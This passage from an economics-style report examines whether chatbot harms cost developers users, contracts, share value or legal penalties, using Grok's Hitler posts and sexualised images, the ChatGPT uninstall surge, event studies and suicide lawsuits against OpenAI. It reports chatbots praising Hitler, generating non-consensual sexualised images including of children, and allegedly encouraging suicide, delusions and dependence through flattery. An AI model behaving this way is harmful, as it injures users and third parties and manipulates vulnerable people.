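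Outsiders can also test a developer's detection system by posing as users in crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents this way in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. If those accounts were typical of new ones and independent of each other, the true chance of an alert is probably no more than about one in five. The system may have detected the danger but failed to send the alerts, and only OpenAI can find out whether it did. The institute had already asked, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, how often the system fails to send alerts it should.

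To make their figures checkable, developers would have to publish the number of harmful replies as well as the number of users in distress, and say whether they are counting users, conversations or messages. They would need to release the classifier's instructions, the results of checking it by hand, and a list of the conversations they left out. They would also have to use the same measure across models, or run the old and new measures side by side, because otherwise a change of definition can look like progress. Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers through secure systems. Those researchers could then draw the sample and check the classifier themselves.

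Companies have a commercial reason not to publish these figures voluntarily. OpenAI's October 2025 figures led to headlines about a million people a week discussing suicide with ChatGPT, while a competitor that published nothing avoided such headlines, however bad its own figures were. Fear of bad publicity can therefore discourage developers from measuring harm, even though it is supposed to make them prevent it.

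## Checking whether users and customers leave after a scandal

Bad publicity costs a developer money only if somebody acts on it, most directly by no longer using the product. Outsiders can check for this without the developer's logs, because several firms estimate how many people use each chatbot and governments announce many of their contracts.

### How the comparison works

A researcher first dates the scandal and chooses an outcome to track. Each outcome has a weakness. Downloads mostly count new users, so they can fall sharply even if no existing user leaves. Daily users include people who pay nothing. Subscriptions are closer to revenue, but someone who paid for a year in advance may not cancel until the year is up. Government contracts take months to negotiate, so a contract signed just after a scandal may reflect a decision officials made before it.

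The researcher then estimates what would have happened without the scandal, because users come and go all the time. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series from a firm that tracks app use, estimated that half of the casual users of AI apps in the United States were dropping out each month by April 2026, and that about a quarter of lapsed users were coming back. Deletions after a scandal are therefore informative only if there are more of them than usual.

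The next step is to compare the developer with its rivals, which allows for anything that affected the whole market, such as school holidays:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{actual}-\text{expected})_{\text{developer}} - (\text{actual}-\text{expected})_{\text{rivals}}.$$

Comparing the change in a chatbot's user numbers after a scandal with the change at its rivals is a form of difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. But rivals are affected too if they gain the users who leave. Suppose two chatbots have 1,000 users each and 100 people switch from the first to the second. The first loses 10% of its users and the second gains 10%, so the estimated loss is 20%, twice the true one.

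Finally, the researcher looks for anything else that happened at the same time, such as a new model, a price change or a burst of advertising. This step causes most of the difficulty in studying Grok, which had two of the most widely reported scandals of any chatbot.

### Grok and Hitler, July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's system prompt over the weekend of 4 July 2025, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok, which answers users publicly on Elon Musk's social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended rounding people up in camps. This extreme failure happened in public and under the developer's own brand, so people were likely to notice it and know which company was responsible.

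xAI reacted within hours. By about 6 p.m. Eastern Time, Grok's account had disowned the posts, and about an hour later it announced that xAI was deleting them and had started blocking hate speech before Grok could post it. xAI also took the chatbot offline for a while. Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which leaves out the change to the prompt. Experts told Czopek that the instructions and the training material had both probably played a part.

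On 9 July, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, as it had planned before the scandal. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* reports that Grok's daily revenue on Apple devices rose 325% within two days, to $419,000, before settling at around $310,000, about three times the earlier level. Daily downloads rose from 52,000 to 197,000. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) puts the app's monthly revenue after store fees at $2.6 million in June and $6.8 million in August, a faster rise than any competitor's.

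These figures rule out a mass departure large enough to outweigh any gains, but they don't show that the scandal did no commercial harm. xAI had launched a model, a $300-a-month subscription and animated companions at about the same time. At that price, roughly 1,100 new subscribers would account for the whole rise in daily revenue, so revenue could have risen even if many more people lost interest. Total usage also seems to have risen. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025) reported that Grok's mobile use grew by nearly 40% in July, but nobody knows whether it would have grown more if Grok had not praised Hitler the day before the launch.

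It is also hard to say when the scandal began. In May, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. Anyone who would leave over such replies might already have left before July, so a small reaction to the July scandal wouldn't prove that users don't care.

### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

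In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group behind *Killer Apps*, put the number of sexualised images at just over three million, using a broader definition that included men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which implies more than 23,000 among all the images.

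On 8 January, X restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced such images there when asked.

Governments in several countries opened investigations, but the product grew. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) used Apptopia's data to report that Grok's share of the American market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. It had been 1.9% in January 2025, so it had been rising by an average of

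$$\frac{14-1.9}{11} = 1.1$$

percentage points a month. If that had continued, the share would have reached 15.1% in January. The actual rise of 3.8 points left it 2.7 points above this trend.

The size of that surplus depends on the shape of the trend. If the share had instead been growing by a constant percentage each month, the expected figure for January would have been

$$14 \times \left(\frac{14}{1.9}\right)^{1/11} \approx 16.8,$$

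and the surplus would shrink to 1 point. A constant percentage can't continue for long, because it would soon take Grok past 100% of the market, but it often describes a young product better than a straight line does. A researcher would also want every monthly figure in between, to see how often the share jumped by a point or two for no particular reason.

Even a surplus of 2.7 points wouldn't show that the scandal helped Grok. The feature that attracted users and the outcry that might have repelled them arrived in the same few days and had the same cause. The feature could have added 2.7 points while the outcry had no effect, or it could have added 5 points while the outcry took away 2.3. The restrictions also came within two weeks, so monthly data combine the effects of all three.

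Grok may also have grown for reasons unrelated to the images. An analyst told Reuters that cross-promotion on X was probably the biggest reason. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) gives that theory mixed support. Fewer than 1% of sessions on X led straight to a session in the Grok app, although that proportion had doubled since December. This figure would miss someone who notices Grok on X and installs the app the next day. The share of Grok's users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters.

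Churn, the share of users who stop using an app in a given period, is the best evidence of whether existing users left. Grok's churn in the United States fell from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026, when the image scandal was at its height. New users tend to leave soonest, so a fall in churn while many new users were joining suggests that few established users left in protest. This is roughly what economics would predict when a product harms people who don't use it. Apptopia estimated that 82% of Grok's weekly American users were male, while most of the reported victims were women, many of whom had presumably never used the app.

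### The decline that came later

Grok eventually lost users. Its downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic data reported by the Wall Street Journal and relayed by Social Media Today. Apptopia's estimates of Grok's share of daily American users rise and fall in a similar way.

| Month | Grok's share |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.6% |
| September 2025 | 8% |
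| December 2025 | 12% |
| January 2026 | 15.2% |
| February 2026 | 15.3% |
| March 2026 | 13.5% |
| May 2026 | 10.6% |
| June 2026 | 8.7% |

The last two figures come from a chart that also includes Meta AI, which lowers every other chatbot's share. But Grok did lose users. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that Grok's daily users in the United States fell 28.2% between April and June. The whole market wasn't shrinking when the decline began. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports estimates from the firm Similarweb that Grok's daily mobile users worldwide fell 12.5% between March and April, while Gemini's grew 19% and Claude's grew 44%.

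Delayed disgust is an unlikely explanation, because people who were appalled in early January had little reason to wait until March to leave. Social Media Today suggests that limiting some functions to paying users shrank the audience. If so, Grok lost more users to the safeguard than to the harm, which would count against the view that commercial incentives favour safety. But the restrictions didn't apply to Grok's own app, so they can't have removed the feature for the people whose downloads AppMagic was counting. Perhaps the app lost its free advertising once the images stopped filling X.

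More ordinary causes could also explain the decline in Grok's use. A fad ended, several senior engineers left, and Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around". Apptopia found that casual users were leaving, which fits a fad. When xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, American downloads rose 16.6% in a month, their first increase since January, according to Apptopia. Grok's usage has jumped visibly each time xAI added new features, but no drop coincides with either scandal.

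### What usage figures count

Reuters reported that Grok's share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Apptopia's own brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), gave 12% and 15.2% for the same months. Reuters' figures are probably higher because they divide the market among only three chatbots. Its shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, whereas the corresponding shares in Apptopia's brief add up to 85.7%, and 15.2 is 17.7% of 85.7, close to Reuters' 17.8%. Grok's share rose on both measures, but taking December's figure from one report and January's from the other would give a rise of either 5.8 points or only 1.2.

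Other discrepancies are harder to explain. In its January 2026 brief, Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT had about 35% of daily American users. A month later, it put the share at 45.3% and described this as part of a decline. Different firms disagree even more because they count different things. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the world market at the end of May 2026. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a share of more than 81% of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September. Researchers should therefore track one firm's figures over time, using one definition, and ignore small changes.

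Apptopia's market shares cover only daily American users of the mobile apps, according to Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026), which first reported them. They leave out websites and, as Nolan notes in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026), companies that connect to a model through the developer interface. For Grok, they also leave out X, where the scandals took place. X's head of product said in early January that the network had just had the highest engagement in its history. SpaceX counted about 89 million monthly users of Grok's features at the end of 2025 and 117 million at the end of March, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). This was a 31% rise in a quarter when the app's share had already begun to slip. SpaceX was about to sell stock and had an incentive to choose a flattering measure,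 but its count does include X, where Grok posted the images.

A chatbot's share can also fall while its number of users grows, so a falling share alone isn't evidence of a boycott. Blacker reported that the market grew by 152% in the year to January 2026. Over the same year, ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3%. If both figures cover the same set of users, ChatGPT had about 65% more daily users at the end of the year than at the start.

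### Businesses and governments as buyers

*Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (Kharazian, 2025) examined spending by companies that use Ramp, an expense-management service. The share of these companies paying for xAI's products rose from 0.6% to 1.5% in July 2025, the month its chatbot posted praise of Hitler. This happened even though businesses ought to react more strongly than consumers, because a chatbot that praises Hitler to their customers would embarrass them too.

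xAI gained less than its rivals that month in percentage points but more in relative terms. Its share rose by 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 for OpenAI and 1.5 for Anthropic, but that was growth of 150%, compared with about 5% for OpenAI and about 16% for Anthropic. Difference-in-differences can give opposite answers in points and in percentages whenever one company starts far smaller than the others, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. More than 98% of these businesses were not paying for xAI's products. Some may have stayed away because of Grok's reputation, and a count of customers who leave would miss them.

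The clearest report of a lost customer involves the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies and technology for the American government. In August 2025, it announced deals to supply federal agencies with chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It had also prepared a deal with xAI. *Grok's "MechaHitler" Meltdown Reportedly Cost xAI a Massive Government Contract*, Landymore's summary of a Wired investigation, reports that staff were astonished that the agency's leaders still wanted Grok the week after the posts, but were told to remove it just before the announcement. Two employees believed the posts were the reason. The agency gave no official explanation.

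"Massive" overstates the size of a contract at these prices. OpenAI was charging a dollar, and heise's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* concluded that xAI had probably not lost much business. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement for xAI to supply Grok at 42 cents per agency, which according to FedScoop runs until March 2027. If the employees were right about the reason, the penalty for an extreme failure was a delay of several weeks in a deal worth almost nothing up front, although early access to federal workers could have led to larger sales.

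Meanwhile, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported on 14 July, six days after the posts, that the Pentagon had given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received contracts with the same ceiling, so xAI did no worse than rivals without such a scandal. Officials probably made the decision before the posts, but they could have postponed the announcement and didn't.

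The image scandal also had no visible effect on the Pentagon, which agreed in February 2026 to use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites press reports that the National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok that other models lacked. At the time of the deal, the Pentagon was also threatening to penalise Anthropic unless it lifted the safeguards on military use of Claude, so at least some safeguards made a model less attractive to this customer.

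The Grok case supports only limited conclusions about other developers. Musk had worked for the same government earlier in 2025, he promotes Grok to his own followers on a network he owns, and he sells it partly on its willingness to offend. A developer that markets its chatbot to schools or hospitals could suffer much more from the same posts.

### What people say they would do

Experiments avoid the problem of simultaneous causes, because the researcher decides who sees the harmful output. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied companion apps, which give users an artificial friend or partner. They first looked at real conversations on two apps and found mental health crises in a small but non-negligible share. They then tested several commercial apps, which often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly. In the last study, they showed people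 risky and unhelpful chatbot replies. People reacted negatively, and the researchers concluded that companies face a growing risk to their reputations.

This is good evidence that people disapprove of such replies when they see them, but weaker evidence that a developer will lose money. Everyone assigned to a risky reply in the experiment saw it, whereas most users of a real app do not see one. Participants could also call a reply bad without giving anything up, but leaving a companion app means giving up a relationship the user may value. Participants disliked unhelpful replies too, so a developer that answered every hint of distress with a stock refusal might also annoy users.

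Surveys about AI in general show a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Apptopia's September 2026 brief compares its own usage data with a Pew survey in which 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. In Apptopia's data, more people were using chatbot apps than a year earlier, although growth had slowed every month in 2026 and daily use had fallen over the summer. Worry about AI may have contributed to the slowdown, but it hasn't stopped most worried people from using chatbots.

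A better experiment would randomly show some of a chatbot's real users an accurate news report about a harmful output, show the others an unrelated story, and track both groups' use and subscriptions for a few months. Model launches and viral features would affect both groups, so the difference between them would be the effect of learning about the failure. The experiment still wouldn't measure the effect of hearing about a scandal from friends for weeks. If 5% of users normally leave in a month and the story raises that to 6%, the researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

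### When ChatGPT users did leave

Users sometimes punish a developer. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A campaign called quitGPT urged people to delete ChatGPT.

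Many users uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal with the US Department of War. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported Sensor Tower's estimate that American uninstalls rose 295% in one day and averaged three times their usual level over the four days to 3 March. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday 28 February. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, up from 124th a month earlier.

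The effect on ChatGPT use was much smaller. Daily American users fell 13% on the Saturday, but people use ChatGPT for work and school, so some of that drop probably happens every weekend. Compared with the previous week, the number was down only 2%. Uninstalls can triple without much effect on daily use if few people normally uninstall the app, or if many of those who delete it rarely used it.

Claude's gain looked dramatic partly because its audience was small. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. In March, Claude's share of daily American users rose from about 4% to 10%, according to Apptopia, while ChatGPT's fell to 38.7%, its fourth monthly decline in a row. Three of those declines happened wholly or partly before the dispute, so the earlier trend explains some of the fall.

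Many of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT. By May, 65.8% of Claude's American users were also using ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Apptopia later found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, so some users cut back without leaving. In the other three pairs of apps it compared, users did not spend less time in the app they already had.

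Businesses may have reacted too, but later. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that the share of Ramp's customers paying for OpenAI's products fell by 2.9 points to 32.3% in April, when Anthropic overtook it with 34.4%. OpenAI's share had been 35.1% in July 2025, so its entire net decline over those nine months came in April. This timing is consistent with companies taking a few weeks to cancel or let subscriptions lapse. But Anthropic had already more than doubled its share of these businesses since July, so it may have won them over with a better product.

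All of this was a reaction to a decision that OpenAI's management had made in public, not to a harmful output, and users could switch to a close substitute from a rival that had just refused to make the same decision. Users rarely have such a clear choice after a harmful output. When Grok praised Hitler, they could call it a malfunction that xAI had fixed by the evening. When ChatGPT mishandles a conversation about suicide, hardly anyone knows whether Gemini or Claude would have done better.

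## Measuring the cost in share prices, lawsuits and insurance

Usage figures don't include costs that have yet to arrive. If Grok's praise of Hitler led people to expect years of lawsuits, fines and nervous advertisers, July's downloads wouldn't show it. Such expectations should lower a listed company's share price almost at once, because the price depends on what investors expect the company to earn. Economists look for such falls with an event study, which compares a share's return after a piece of news with the return it would probably have had otherwise.

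### How an event study works

The researcher begins with the market model, which describes how a share usually moves with the rest of the market:

$$R_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the percentage return on company $i$'s share on day $t$, and $R_{m,t}$ is the return on a share index. The constant $\alpha_i$ is the share's average drift on days when the index stands still, $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share follows the index, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the movement that the index doesn't explain. The researcher estimates $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ from perhaps 250 trading days before the event. The abnormal return on the day of the news is the actual return minus the predicted one:

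$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i R_{m,t}).$$

News can leak early or take a day or two to sink in, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days to get the cumulative abnormal return:

$$CAR_i = \sum_{t=t_1}^{t_2} AR_{i,t}.$$

Suppose $\hat\alpha$ is 0.02% and $\hat\beta$ is 1.2, and the index falls 1% on the day a chatbot scandal breaks. The model predicts a fall of 1.18%. If the share actually falls 3%, its abnormal return is −1.82%. With abnormal returns of −0.5% and +0.3% on the next two days, the cumulative abnormal return is −2.02%. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is a loss of about $40 billion.

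### Why one scandal rarely shows up

That $40 billion may mean nothing, because shares move for all sorts of reasons that the model doesn't include. If a share's daily unexplained movement has a standard deviation of 1.8%, the standard deviation over three days is

$$1.8\% \times \sqrt{3} \approx 3.1\%.$$

A fall of 2.02% or more would then happen by chance in about a quarter of all three-day periods. A loss passes the usual 95% test only if it exceeds 1.96 times 3.1%, or about 6.1%, which is more than $120 billion for the $2 trillion company. A scandal that destroyed $50 billion of the company's value would very probably go undetected, and a billion-dollar verdict, at 0.05% of its value, would be far too small to detect.

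A narrower window helps if the researcher knows exactly when the news came out. Over one day the threshold is 3.5%, or about $70 billion. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% on 8 February 2023, after its chatbot Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement. That is far beyond the threshold, but an event study can show that a fall was unusual without showing what caused it. Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and investors were probably more worried about Google's search business than about Bard's error.

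Most of the developers in the news had no share price to study. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all private when Grok praised Hitler and when the first families sued OpenAI. A researcher could instead study a listed company that owns part of the developer, but the effect would be much smaller. If an investor worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a developer worth $500 billion, and a scandal cuts the developer's value by 10%, the investor loses $12.5 billion, or about 0.4% of its own value.

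The index can also react to the news. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of July 2020, when Intel announced delays to its new chips and the shares of its competitor AMD rose. This made an index that included AMD higher than it would otherwise have been, so the model predicted too high a return for Intel and overstated Intel's loss.

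A chatbot scandal could bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the true effect on the developer is −4%, its $\beta$ is 1.2, and its rivals make up 30% of the index. If the rivals gain 3% because customers may switch to them, the index rises 0.9% and the estimated effect is −5.1%. If they lose 3% because investors now expect stricter rules for every chatbot, the estimated effect is −2.9%. Johannesson and colleagues suggest trying several indices, leaving out affected rivals, and looking at price movements within the day. If the estimates differ a lot, the researcher shouldn't put much weight on any of them.

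### Studies that pool many failures

Averaging over many events cancels much of the noise. With $N$ independent events and a window of $L$ days, the smallest average loss that passes the 95% test is about

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{L/N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily standard deviation. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. At a daily standard deviation of 1.8%, a sample of that size can detect an average three-day loss of about 0.6%. At 3%, which is more typical of small companies, it can detect about 0.9%.

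They found that the failures lowered the companies' value, that small companies suffered more than large ones, and that recent failures did more damage than older ones. The sample is big enough to support the first finding. The average may not apply to failures in general, because such samples, like the incident databases, usually come from the news. The 120 events also aren't fully independent if several happened during the same sell-off of technology shares.

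Song and colleagues also found that inaccurate services cost companies the most, followed by unsafe services, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment. The 120 events are split among these four kinds of failure, so each group may have only about 30 events, and neighbouring ranks could easily be in the wrong order. If the ranking is right, investors care most about failures that make the product less useful to the people paying for it.

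In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), Durongkadej, Hu and Wang reported a much larger effect, an average short-term loss of 21.04% across five American companies. Ordinary noise can't explain a loss that large. With five events and a daily standard deviation of 1.8%, the three-day average would have a standard error of only 1.4%. But an average of five can depend almost entirely on one company. For example, four losses of 5% and one of 85% average 21%. Other terrible news that coincided with the AI incidents could also produce an average that large.

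In the same sample, companies with AI incidents also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than companies without them. The incidents could have caused this, but struggling companies may also be less careful with technology, and their shares fall further on any bad news. The sample isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Multiplying 21% by the value of a chatbot developer wouldn't give a reliable estimate of what a scandal costs. The reported effect on the rest of the financial industry, −0.13% over three days, is so small that it would probably disappear if measured against a slightly different index.

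Investors could also punish risky companies by demanding a higher return before buying their shares, which makes it more expensive for those companies to raise money. Shen (2026) tested for this in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks from 2016 to 2025. The articles yielded usable daily measures of four kinds of risk, but only the measure of misinformation news reliably predicted which shares had higher returns. The peaks in that measure came mainly from news about laws and government policy, so even this result may have little to do with false chatbot outputs.

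In theory, investors shouldn't demand extra return for the risk that a single chatbot causes harm, because someone who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little when one of them has a scandal. The expected cost of the scandal should still lower that company's share price. Shen couldn't test the categories where encouragement of self-harm would most naturally fall, because those categories produced no usable measure.

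### Separating lost reputation from fines and damages

A fall in share price combines what the company will pay in court with what it will lose because people no longer want to deal with it. For a claim about markets without regulators, the difference is crucial. Jonathan Karpoff and several co-authors developed a way to separate the two. They measure the total fall in the company's value, subtract the fines, damages and other legal costs, and treat what remains as lost reputation:

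$$\text{reputational loss} = \text{fall in value} - \text{legal penalties} - \text{correction}.$$

The correction matters mostly for accounting fraud. If a company has exaggerated its profits, part of the fall just returns the share to the price it would have had if investors had known the truth.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin applied this method in 2008 to hundreds of American companies that regulators had pursued for misleading accounts. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the truth came out. Of that extra loss, $0.36 came from legal penalties and $2.71, about seven and a half times as much, came from lost reputation.

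Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found a very different result for pollution in 2005. Companies caught breaking environmental rules also lost value, but by roughly as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so almost none of the loss was reputational. Armour, Mayer and Polo later found the same contrast among British financial firms. Those that had wronged customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times their fines, while those that had wronged third parties suffered no detectable reputational losses.

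The usual explanation is that a bad reputation hurts a company when the people it harmed stop doing business with it. Defrauded investors and cheated customers can take their money elsewhere, but people living downstream of a polluting factory were never buying anything from it.

This method counts any loss the researcher fails to subtract as damage to reputation. If a chatbot scandal makes investors expect a new law, an expensive retraining programme or a ban on a profitable feature, the expected cost is included in the reputational loss. Researchers also have to estimate penalties that courts may not impose for years. The method is more likely to overstate reputational loss than understate it, at least when the legal costs are still uncertain, which makes the near-zero result for pollution more convincing.

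### Violence against people who never used the chatbot

Someone attacked by a chatbot's user is in much the same position as the person downstream of the factory. If Karpoff's pattern holds for chatbots, a developer whose product encourages an attack on a stranger will lose little reputation, and courts and regulators will impose nearly all of its costs. In the earlier worked example, the developer's share of the harm, θ, would then be close to zero in a country with no relevant law.

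The pattern may not transfer completely to chatbots. A shooting frightens parents whose children use the same chatbot, so they might react as customers even though they weren't harmed. Advertisers and business clients may also dislike the association more than a factory's customers dislike dirty water. But Grok's sexualised images mostly harmed people who didn't use it, and its audience kept growing at the height of the scandal.

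Nobody has tested this directly. A researcher would need to sort AI incidents by whether the victim was a customer, then compare the average abnormal returns of the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point, given a three-day standard deviation of 3.1%, the researcher would need about 600 incidents in each group. There have been far fewer publicised cases of listed companies' chatbots encouraging violence, so a test would have to include many other kinds of AI.

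The legal penalty for this kind of harm is also uncertain, because the attacker makes his own decision to act after using the chatbot. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that argument and customers behave as Karpoff's work predicts, the developer would pay almost nothing for such an attack.

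### What SpaceX told its investors about Grok

Share prices give at best a rough total of the cost, while company filings and court records give smaller but more exact figures. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and published its share-sale filing in May. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reports that SpaceX warned investors in the filing about Grok's "Spicy" mode for sexual images and videos and its "Unhinged" voice mode. The company said these modes could lead to non-consensual images and harassing or abusive content, which could in turn lead to investigations, lawsuits and an advertiser backlash.

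An earlier version had already raised a more serious possibility. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt* (2026) quotes its warning that government action could include "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Losing access to a country's market would cost far more than losing a lawsuit, but only governments can impose that penalty.

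SpaceX reserved $500 million or more for litigation, but only part of that was for claims about Grok. Even the whole sum is modest next to the company's finances. SpaceX had revenue of $18.6 billion in 2025, so $500 million is about 2.7% of a year's sales. According to the same filing, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so about twelve days of those payments would cover $500 million.

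A reserve can understate expected cost because American accounting rules require a company to record a legal loss only once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. The reserve leaves out claims that are merely possible and lawsuits not yet filed. The expected cost of Grok's conduct could therefore be higher than SpaceX's reserve for it. But that cost wasn't large enough to make SpaceX drop the two modes before it described them to investors as a danger.

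A reserve doesn't include the business lost when potential customers never sign a contract. Gizmodo cites a Reuters review of more than 400 federal uses of AI in 2025 for which the government had named a supplier. Grok or xAI appeared in three, and OpenAI in 234. Some agencies may have avoided Grok because of its reputation, but OpenAI had also been selling chatbots for longer.

### Lawsuits over self-harm and delusions

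In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability means that a company pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI used technology for blocking requests to protect copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, it fits the economic theory well, because copyright owners are easy to identify and quick to sue.

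OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its November 2025 response that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT. Both sides may be right about the facts they emphasise, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still make things worse in other messages. A court would have to decide whether those messages caused the death.

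Other families also sued OpenAI. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle the California cases together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Like a rise in incident counts, this increase doesn't show that ChatGPT became more dangerous during the year.

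OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If courts agree, strict product liability would not apply, and the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. But National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) cites Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, in which a federal court treated the chatbot as a product at an early stage.

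That case will probably never produce a verdict. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, announced a settlement with her and several other families. They didn't disclose the amounts, so rivals, insurers and investors can only guess what the harm cost the companies, which makes the settlement of very little use for measuring financial incentives.

One group of plaintiffs in the coordinated cases represents someone other than a user. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. The man's estate brought a separate case in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI argued the federal case was too similar to the state one, and that the judge disagreed. The judge ruled on which courts could hear the claims, not on whether they were true.

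### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI deceived parents and other customers by telling them its products were safe when they were harmful. For example, the states say the products promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide, and encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human feeling to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

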